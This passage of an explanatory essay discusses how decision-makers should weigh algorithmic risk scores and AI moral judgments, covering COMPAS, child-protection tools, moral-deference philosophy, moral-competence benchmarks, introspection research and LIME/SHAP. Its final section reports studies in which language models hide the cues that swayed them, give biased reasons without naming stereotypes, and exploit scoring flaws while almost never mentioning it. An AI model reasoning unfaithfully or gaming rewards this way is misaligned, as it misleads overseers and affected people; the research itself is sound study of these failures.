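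The opposite mistake is to assume that a score includes something it leaves out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to consider it separately, and many may not know that. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) raises the same worry. A judge who thinks the score already accounts for the crime's seriousness may give it no weight.

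Some users don't start from a probability. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 and the chance that the child would be removed from home, which was 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. The workers seem to have discussed only the score, which doesn't by itself give them odds to adjust.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, work out what happens when people habitually treat a system's information as separate from their own. The result depends on the overlap, the share of the system's information that the person already has. When the overlap is small, the recommendation helps. When it is moderate, a weak system makes decisions worse than they would be without it, even though its output is informative, and only a stronger one helps. When it is large, giving the person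 the recommendation is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the system should decide alone.

This is a mathematical model, but people do seem to make the mistake it assumes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much the predictions relied on the same information as their own assessments.

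### However involved humans are

The summary of *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that a decision-maker who doesn't know the reasons for a prediction can't give it appropriate weight. It concludes that using opaque statistical software to decide how to treat people is unjustified, "however involved humans are along the way".

The main example is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court convicted in 2013 of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge cited COMPAS risk assessments in sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. The state's Supreme Court allowed this, partly because it expected judges to use their discretion and disregard scores that didn't fit the other evidence. *Supervising Automated Decisions* calls this "an unhappy compromise". Judges shouldn't adjust the tool's predictions if it predicts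 better than people, and they shouldn't use it if it predicts worse.

The detailed argument is more moderate than the summary. Good statistical evidence of a tool's accuracy is enough when the tool predicts something other than the conduct of the person the decision is about, such as whether a treatment will work or whether two DNA samples match. Reasons are necessary when the tool predicts what that person will do, as the family's risk score partly does. It would be wrong to imprison someone because their parents separated, so a court has to know whether the prediction rests on facts of that kind. If it does, the court should disregard the prediction entirely, because giving it slightly less weight would still be unfair.

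A caseworker can adjust a tool's estimate instead of either obeying the tool or abandoning it. A tool can be more accurate than caseworkers on average, and more accurate still when combined with one new fact. If the grandmother moved in yesterday, the 30% almost certainly doesn't reflect her, and a caseworker who refused to adjust it would be ignoring useful information. The objection succeeds only where caseworkers can't tell which of their facts the system lacks.

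### Finding out what the score leaves out

The simplest remedy is to give users a list of the system's inputs. The consultant who saw trouble coming could safely add that concern to the assessment, because everyone knew that the assessment covered only 30 days. A list is less useful in the grandmother's case, because it doesn't show whether the system already accounts for her influence. The system may have an input for adults in the household but give it no weight, or it may have no such input but pick up her influence through school attendance.

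If the system has an input for the grandmother, the agency can test it without examining the model's internals. *Supervising Automated Decisions* recommends changing inputs one at a time and watching the prediction. The agency could delete the grandmother from the file and run the system again. If the score rises from 30% to about 46%, which doubles the odds, the system had already given her full weight. If it stays at 30%, that input made no difference, though she may still have affected the score through the school records.

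Holstein and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people what a model lacks. They asked 664 people to predict house sale prices with a model's help, and prompted some of them to think about features that the model didn't take into account. People prompted while making their predictions were more likely to combine the model's figure with their own judgement, but they were no more accurate. Among people with little experience of house prices, learning about the missing features only during training made predictions worse. Predicting house prices is very different from protecting children, and in every condition people with the model were more accurate than the model alone. Still, the experiment suggests that people can know what a model lacks without knowing how much to adjust for it.

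They would learn more from a readable model. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) notes that some readable models let a decision-maker add factors from outside the database and seem to predict reoffending as well as opaque ones. Where that is true, the weighting problem is a strong reason to choose the readable model.

People may also learn how an opaque system tends to behave. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) mentions doctors who reported learning over time how to interpret alerts about cardiac arrest. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who can read an animal's small signs. But a doctor soon finds out whether a patient's heart has stopped, while a caseworker who cancels a visit may never hear of the family again. The caseworker would also have to start learning again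 each time the system was retrained.

If an agency has neither a readable model nor quick feedback, it could let staff depart from the score only when they know a fact that the system almost certainly lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* supports a similar rule, which lets people override the score when the data contain errors or the case has unusual features. Under the agency's rule, staff could act on Ana's receipt for the debt she has cleared, and on the letter about her permanent job if it arrived after the lender ran the model. They could also take account of the grandmother if she moved in after the agency last updated its records. If she has lived there for a year, the caseworker could not depart from the 30%, even though the system may never have taken her into account.

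## Is getting the moral answer right enough?

Deciding whether to take a child from its parents involves factual questions, such as whether the child's grandmother has moved in, and moral ones, such as how great a risk of harm justifies removal. Developers could build a system that answers both kinds. Philosophers disagree about how much is wrong with deferring to such a system on moral questions if its answers are right.

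### An app with all the answers

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app called Google Morals that answers moral questions reliably but gives no reasons. Many people, Howell included, feel that something is wrong with relying on this app, though few people mind relying on Google Maps to find a restaurant.

Gary uses the app because he wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own intuitions. He has no patience for moral theory, and he fears that studying it would only make his mistakes more sophisticated. So he looks up every moral question and does what the app recommends. His actions are right, and he is being rather responsible, given how little he trusts himself. Howell therefore looks for the fault in Gary's character. A generous person believes in giving, wants to give and feels glad to have given, and each of these strengthens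 the others. The beliefs Gary gets from the app come without the feelings and the motivation, so he might not care when he learns that he ought to give away much of his money.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks that Gary lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons, and the reasons from the verdict, in similar cases. Practice develops these abilities, but being told the answer usually doesn't. Suppose Gary asks whether it is wrong to hurt animals that can't reason, and the app answers yes. He may still not know what to think about animals that have no concept of themselves, because he doesn't know why the inability to reason made no difference.

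Hills holds that understanding also affects an action's moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told them to acts rightly, but not for the reasons that make the action right. A virtuous person responds to those reasons directly.

Howell doubts that understanding is all that matters, and compares two people. Ursula has no theories and is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing, has the right feelings and gives others good advice. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic values from the app and can then explain everything that follows from them. Ursula seems the better person, although she understands less. Hills replies that a belief taken on trust need not stay separate from the rest of a person's character. Trusting someone else could be the first step towards the unity of belief and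 feeling that Howell admires. Hills adds that people who "just see" that something is right may not care much about it either.

Sarah McGrath uses this unease to raise a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts for people to discover. If such facts exist, relying on someone who knows them should be as normal as relying on an expert in any other field, but it seems suspect. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that it seems suspect for the same reason as deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than you are. This would explain unease about taking a friend's moral advice better than unease about Google Morals, since everyone knows the app is better placed to judge.

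David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and even obligatory. Suppose a caseworker makes the wrong moral decision in 15 of every 100 difficult cases, and a system would do so in only five. If she relies on her own judgement, she wrongs ten more families, and her growth as a moral agent does little to make up for that.

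Enoch attributes the unease about moral deference to the link between moral judgements and emotions. People respond emotionally to the particular things that make an action wrong, such as a child's fear, and being told only that the action is wrong doesn't supply these. Enoch sees this unease as one instance of a wider discomfort with opaque evidence in moral matters. A recommendation without reasons is opaque evidence, so on Enoch's account people will probably feel uneasy about following it even when they should.

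### What the family loses

These philosophers disagree more about what is lost by deferring to others' moral judgment than about whether to defer. Hills accepts that some people should defer, and discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who firmly opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its subtler forms. He should believe the women who point them out. Howell allows that deferring may almost always be right when finding the answer for oneself would be very burdensome.

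The loss Howell describes falls mainly on the official. A family that may lose a child has far more at stake in the decision than in the caseworker's character, so Enoch has the stronger argument here. The loss of understanding is different because it can harm the next family. A caseworker who doesn't know why the last answer was right can't tell whether different circumstances call for a different one. She also has nothing to tell the parents except that the system recommended the decision.

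Much depends on what the caseworker takes on trust. Howell sees little wrong with relying on someone else for the facts behind a moral decision, so the caseworker may rely on an estimate that a child has a 30% risk of serious harm. Howell is somewhat more troubled by a churchgoer who asks a priest what the churchgoer's own values imply. The caseworker is in this position if her agency has openly decided that a 20% risk justifies a visit and the system applies that rule. The most troubling case is taking the values themselves from someone else. If the screen shows only the word "visit", the caseworker can't tell which of these she is doing, and she may be adopting a view about families that nobody at the agency has considered.

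She also needs some evidence that the system is a moral expert. The podcast episode *Are there moral experts*, an interview with McGrath, addresses what people would have to know about someone before treating them as one. Checking a record of past answers seems to require already knowing the right answers, and anyone who knew them wouldn't need an expert. Howell sensibly replies that people can check an adviser on questions they can judge, then rely on the adviser for others. But this works only if success on the first questions is a good guide to success on the others, which for a machine depends on what it learned in training.

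### Learning from verdicts

Developers can train a system on moral questions by showing it many situations with people's verdicts on them. The developers of Delphi, an early system of this kind, trained it to model common moral intuitions. Chatbot developers also have people compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that model. Neither method requires anyone to give reasons for their judgments. A system can therefore learn to agree with people very often even if its training data contains no reasons.

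Two systems can agree with people's moral judgments equally often on one set of cases but differ widely on another. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 cases in which one person deceives another. People condemn 950 of the deceptions and accept 50, such as hiding the plans for a surprise party. A system that condemned every deception would agree with people 95% of the time. Another system might respond to whether the deceived person would object on learning the truth. It might also agree with people only 95% of the time, because it sometimes misjudges what a person would mind. If 300 of the next 1,000 cases are harmless surprises, the first system's agreement falls to 70%, while the second's could stay at 95%.

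Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw an analogy with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would not be good at maths, because it would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Similarly, a system that perfectly predicted people's moral verdicts would reproduce their prejudices.

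### Responding to reasons without stating them

Like Ursula, the system that allows for surprise parties responds to a reason, whether or not it can state it. People can also state a reason without responding to it. A swindler, for example, may be able to explain very well why fraud is wrong.

In a 2018 paper prompted largely by the debate on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made responsiveness to reasons a condition of human control over machines. Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. By "system" they mean the whole arrangement of people, rules and devices.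 A child-protection agency could therefore meet the tracking condition with a model that has no information about grandmothers, as long as its caseworkers reliably supplied what the model left out.

Tracking requires the outcome to change when the reasons do, but the machine doesn't have to state or understand those reasons. If a child's only capable carer moves away, the agency's decision may have to change, but it should stay the same if the family changes its surname.

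Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that getting the moral answer right would not be enough for autonomous weapons. They imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins the army when his country fights a just war against them. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, but it still seems wrong to send him. They also imagine a sociopath who hates nobody but doesn't see the harm he does as any reason against doing it. They think machines are like the sociopath because machines lack the mental states needed to act for reasons at all, so even a weapon that chose all its targets correctly would not choose them for the right reasons.

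Both soldiers are disturbing partly because of what they might do next. The racist would probably start killing civilians if he thought he could get away with it, and the sociopath might do so if it became convenient. A weapon shown to spare civilians in new circumstances would not raise that worry. The remaining objection is that a person's death should matter to whoever, or whatever, causes it. This resembles Susienka's point about bearing the moral weight of a decision, and it is strongest when the decision is to kill. Even then, a large enough fall in wrongful deaths might outweigh it. The objection is very weak in the case of Ana's loan, because a correct refusal by a person who took no interest in her would hardly be better than one by a machine.

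### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, apply a similar distinction to the language models behind chatbots. In a *Nature* paper from February 2026, they argue that good moral performance doesn't establish moral competence, because a model can give the right answer without basing it on the considerations that make it right. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes the argument through a co-author, the philosopher Joshua May. Several studies had found that people prefer AI's moral advice to advice from humans, including the ethics columnist of the *New York Times*. Some researchers concluded that the models had moral expertise. May objects that this "assumes more than plausible-sounding advice".

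A model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem". Language models have been trained on most of the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want tests built from new cases, designed so that a model can't succeed by predicting the answer the questioner wants.

Models are also brittle. In one study that Haas and colleagues cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a brief open-ended reply instead of a multiple-choice answer. Moral questions also involve many details, only some of which are relevant. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine before a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both kinds of detail. Haas and colleagues also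 point out that moral norms differ between cultures, and think that culturally specific tests may be necessary.

Haas and colleagues care about competence mainly for a practical reason. They argue that it is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform well at scale, for example in allocating organs. Someone who believes that a proven record is enough could accept this, because it treats competence as part of the evidence for a good future record. Haas and colleagues add that showing how and why a model responds as it does to a moral question would help the public trust it.

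Some writers set the standard higher. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. That may be true, but an agency that wants to know whether right answers will continue needs only a more modest kind of moral competence, responsiveness to the right considerations. May doubts that current models have this responsiveness but allows that future ones might. Tests of it exist, and their results are mixed.

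### When the relevant facts are buried

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. The first used 12 short stories from earlier research, including the well-known dilemma of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that might save his dying wife. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features of the story, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a judgement and identify any further information it needed. Members of the public did the same. Then 590 other people without expert training compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

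The second experiment used 12 new stories that the models could not have seen. The researchers removed morally loaded words and left in irrelevant details, so the models had to identify what mattered. They also added answers by professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the answers.

Kilov and colleagues report a score β for each model relative to the human answers. The chance that a reader prefers the model's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so β = 0 means an even chance and β = 0.33 means 58%. Converted in this way, the results for picking out the relevant features are:

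| Model | Standard stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference from people |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference from people |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference from people | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference from people | No significant difference from people |

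On the standard stories, no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse than people at finding what mattered, and two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also did worse at weighing it. None did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. It looks more modest in percentages, since readers still preferred Claude's answers 41% of the time. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each story. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models did worse in the second. But the new stories, unlike the old ones, were both unpublished and cluttered, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these two changes. The models may have lost their advantage because they could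 no longer draw on commentary from their training data, because they handled the extra details poorly, or both.

The readers are another limitation, because they rated the professional philosophers no higher than the ordinary participants. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or perhaps untrained readers can't tell the difference, in which case the scores measure how convincing an answer seems. All six models are also old now, so the experiment is much better evidence about how to test models than about what current models can do.

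### Twenty-three thousand criteria

*MOREBENCH* (2025) replaces readers' impressions with expert checklists. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act, such as deciding whether to bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something critically important. A perfect answer would meet every positive criterion and no negative one.

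The makers applied the criteria mainly to "thinking traces", the text that a model produces before its final answer, which may not report what really led to that answer. Across 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Qwen3, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about logical process, which concern how an answer weighs conflicting considerations. The text of the paper gives averages of 77.5% and 41.5%, but these don't match its results for the individual models. On logical process, the larger Qwen3 model scored 65% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27%. In one case about AI chess tutors, Gemini did not identify the risk that pupils who relied on them too heavily could stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament.

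The low scores look less alarming when compared with those of human experts. The makers asked a few experts to write high-quality analyses of about 500 words each for 30 dilemmas, and these scored 0.53 out of 1 on average. Other experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55. These results suggest that the criteria don't favour one side and that good reasoning can miss a large part of the checklist.

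The scores depend partly on how much a model writes down. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the larger Claude Opus 4.1 on all five kinds of criteria, and the benchmark's makers suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For models such as GPT-5, they could see only a summary of the trace. A model that took a consideration into account without mentioning it would get no credit. The benchmark therefore measures stated reasons more directly than responsiveness to reasons, and Ursula would do badly on it.

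### A more favourable reading

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates models because it compares two different tasks. The experts had to list everything a good analysis might include, while the models had to write an analysis. Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task on 100 of the dilemmas. The lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%.

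This is good evidence that the models know which considerations tend to matter. It is less clear that they can tell which ones matter most in a given case, because a long list can include the right considerations without showing how important each one is. Four much weaker models captured between 81% and 86%. One of them, Mistral 7B, whose ordinary answers scored only 54%, captured 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a small, old model does about as well as a leading one, the test probably doesn't measure the harder parts of moral judgement.

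Zhu and Lazar also examined the experts' criteria. The instructions had asked for criteria that each covered a single point and that most good answers would meet, but many bundled points together or required one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 published dilemmas and proposed more general wording where it found a problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. The revisions changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

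How much this rise shows depends on what the rewriting removed. For example, a criterion for the medicine dilemma might require an answer to notice that falsified reports could lead the regulator to halt supplies to every hospital. A more general version might require only that the answer consider the consequences of breaking the rules. The general version is fairer if the regulator's reaction was just one philosopher's favourite argument, but if the right answer depends on that reaction, an answer could get full marks while overlooking it. The view that a person must judge each case rests on details like the regulator's reaction.

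After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. Either small models are as good at this kind of moral analysis as large ones, or the revised criteria are too easy to reveal a difference. Zhu and Lazar lean towards the first explanation, at least for the kind of analysis the benchmark requires.

They also counted points that appeared on only one side's lists, using 100 dilemmas in which the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. The models still had 2.26 times as many of these extra points as the experts. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned framing and method, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The experts had 917 extra points about consequences, harms and benefits, and the models had 878. The experts more often added effects specific to the case, such as those on someone's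 career or on an institution.

The reanalysis makes it hard to argue that models reason badly about dilemmas that someone has written up clearly. It doesn't contradict Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, where the difficulty was finding the relevant facts. Zhu and Lazar say that a model could do well on their test and still fail in messier situations, and that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further, describing current systems as probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It invites sceptics to try the best models on their own dilemmas. That is worth doing, but someone who types in a dilemma has usually already picked out the relevant facts. The newest models in the reanalysis were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these studies tested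 the stronger models that companies have released since.

### What would show that right answers will continue

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing tests for mostly measuring whether models match human judgements. A better test for the child-protection agency would start from new case files as long and untidy as real ones. Its staff would then make two altered copies of each file. In one, they would change a fact that clearly ought to change the decision, such as whether a capable adult lives with the child. In the other, they would change something that ought to make no difference, such as the family's surname or the order of the paragraphs.

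The system would have to handle both copies correctly. If it recommended a visit to every family, it would correctly ignore irrelevant changes but miss every relevant one. If it changed its recommendation after every change, it would catch the relevant ones but also react to irrelevant ones. Models have had trouble with irrelevant changes. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports a 2024 study in which leading models gave consistent answers only 60% to 80% of the time when researchers reworded the same dilemma. Zhu and Lazar cite more recent work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

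Consistency is necessary but doesn't show that a system is right, since a prejudiced system could be consistent. The agency also needs some cases with known answers, and it could start with the many cases on which people of very different moral outlooks agree. Where reasonable people disagree, it could check that the system takes into account the main considerations on each side. Some files should leave out a crucial fact, so that the right response is to find out more before deciding.

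Suppose the system takes 300 such tests and passes them all. If it failed in 1% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so its failure rate is probably below 1%. But this holds only for cases like the ones in the test. The system might still get the answer wrong for a kind of family that the staff never thought of.

A system that has passed every test will eventually recommend something that surprises everyone at the agency. It may have responded to a fact in the file that the staff overlooked, or it may have made its first serious mistake. Its record makes the first explanation more likely, but to find out which is true of this family, the staff would need to know which facts the recommendation depended on.

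## Are stated reasons the real reasons?

The agency's staff could ask the system which facts its recommendation depended on. If it is a language model, it will answer fluently, as a caseworker would. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that people who accept the caseworker's answer but want to examine the system's inner workings apply a double standard.

Zerilli and colleagues had in mind proposals such as that of a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 opposed using any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. We don't require this of judges. To explain why Mary stayed in on Saturday, it is enough to say that she is saving for a house, and a description of her neurons would not help. Zerilli and colleagues point out that human brains are opaque too, and that people often invent their reasons afterwards.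 Some judges, for example, settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent. So a machine that lists the main factors for and against an applicant, with rough weights, already gives as much explanation as we get from people.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, and would accept stricter standards for machines that became much more accurate and fair than people. The Psychologist, however, describes a team of researchers who warn that strict transparency rules for algorithms more accurate than people could harm society, because we only imagine that we understand the people they would replace. The magazine sensibly adds that someone would first have to show that the algorithms are more accurate.

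### Stockings, faces and moral opinions

The charge rests on a factual claim, that people's stated reasons are often not what moved them. Much of the evidence goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. In another study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the one on the right.

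In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of these reasons may have been true. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, the pairs made no difference to half of those who gave it, and nobody can tell which students those were.

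The study that should most worry a lender showed students one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the cold interview found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most of the others found them attractive. The students who disliked him said that his accent and manner had put them off, but in fact their dislike had made these things irritating.

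Nisbett and Wilson think people often explain themselves by applying general theories about causes, without observing their own minds. Readers of a sad story said that a passage about a messy crib had made it more moving, although the story was just as moving without it. People who had not read the passage predicted the same effect, so the readers could have been relying on the same theory. Such theories give the right answer when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. A loan officer probably knows when a recent bankruptcy has led him to refuse a loan, but probably not when the applicant's accent has influenced him.

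These studies can't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, when only the process is a proper object of introspection. On this account, a shopper could correctly report that she had compared the stockings for sheerness without knowing that their position had affected the comparison. This may well answer the sceptics, but it does little to help an applicant who suspects discrimination, because the applicant wants to know what caused the decision.

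Differences between groups don't show which people gave false reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) solved this problem with a conjuring trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he secretly handed over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they later claimed to have noticed are included.

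The other participants explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from the same university, describes a similar trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

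The trick also works on moral opinions, which people may care about more than jam. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in a park rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. When participants turned back to discuss their answers, a strip of paper had come off the page, reversing the meaning of two statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail to fight terrorism now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen an extreme rating, they missed 31% of the reversals.

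These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. They don't show that most stated reasons are like this, because the researchers misled participants about what they had chosen, and in ordinary life people are rarely wrong about that. But the explanations of real and false choices looked much alike, so an applicant can't tell whether an officer's reasons are the real ones by how convincing they sound.

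### How LIME and SHAP produce reasons

Ana's lender uses a model that gives no reasons, so the lender would need a separate method to produce them. LIME is one such method, and it explains one case at a time. It makes many copies of Ana's file with small changes, such as an extra month in her job or a lower card balance, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the copies most like her real file. The formula adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each month or dollar, and LIME presents these numbers as the explanation.

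Babic and colleagues compare this to drawing a straight line that touches a curve. The line can match the curve closely near one point but not everywhere, so another applicant would get a different formula. Suppose each extra month in her job would now add one point to Ana's 58%. She has been there for four months, so the formula predicts 66% after a year. If the model stops adding points after six months, her score will be only 60%, and the lender will refuse her again.

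SHAP divides up the difference between Ana's score and a typical one. It uses a method from game theory to work out how much each member of a group contributed to a joint result. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with two people who share a taxi. If Alice books it, the ride costs $10, and Bob adds $10 when he joins. Bob has a worse customer rating, so if he books it, the ride costs $15, and Alice adds $5. The total is $20 either way. The method averages the amount each person adds across the two orders, so Alice should pay (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob (15 + 10)/2 = $12.50.

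SHAP treats Ana's details like the passengers, averaging each detail's effect over every possible order. Suppose a typical applicant scores 70%. Changing that applicant's time in their job to Ana's lowers the score to 66%, and then changing the card balance to hers lowers it to 58%. In the other order, changing the card balance lowers the score to 60%, and then changing the time in the job lowers it to 58%. Time in the job therefore accounts for (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points of the drop, and the card balance for (8 + 10)/2 = 9. A model with 20 inputs has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so SHAP usually has to estimate these averages.

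SHAP may divide a score fairly among the inputs, but the model need not contain any step that subtracts nine points for a card balance. SHAP's result depends only on how outputs change with inputs, so it would be the same for a short list of rules and a huge network if they always produced the same scores.

An explanation can even name the wrong factor. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. If ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, a second model fitted to the system's outputs might predict them fairly well from age and report age as the reason, which would be badly misleading and hide discrimination. Peters also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original.

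LIME and SHAP still have one advantage over the people who chose stockings, because they run the model on altered files to see what changes. The shoppers could only guess how they would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order.

### When language models write out their reasoning

Language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit something that influenced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave the models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). In another, they told the models which answer they favoured. These cues led the models to choose wrong answers, reducing accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points over 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations of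 answers that agreed with the cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

In another experiment, researchers wrote ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence about each, and then swapped the evidence between them. The models sometimes treated a fact as important when it counted against one person and unimportant when it counted against the other. Their explanations cited the evidence but did not mention the stereotype. A lender could easily mistake such an explanation for a fair assessment.

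Companies later trained models to reason at length before answering, which might have made the written reasoning more faithful. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning left it out in 75% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 61%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was on average longer than its faithful reasoning.

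Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. If an agency rewarded a system for agreeing with its senior staff, the system might learn to guess what those staff wanted and still give the child's welfare as its reason.

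Planted hints may exaggerate the problem, since a model can follow a hint without any reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one argument was a rationalisation. By their measure, this happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

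The same version of Claude looked very unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly faithful in the other because the studies measured different things. Arcuschin and colleagues could detect rationalisation only when it led to contradictory answers, while Chen and colleagues counted every failure to mention an influence. Chen and colleagues' hints are a better guide to what might happen in lending, because a loan file can contain many cues that the lender would rather not see in a refusal letter, and a bias can be consistent enough to produce no contradictions.

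Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more informative when a model can't solve a problem without it, as with a long calculation. But a language model can probably reach a verdict on a one-page loan application without writing anything, so the text might play no part in the verdict. Companies have since replaced all the models in these studies, and the percentages may be quite different for newer ones. A lender could repeat Chen and colleagues' test on its own system by adding a note to some files saying that a manager expects a refusal.

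### Should the standard be different?

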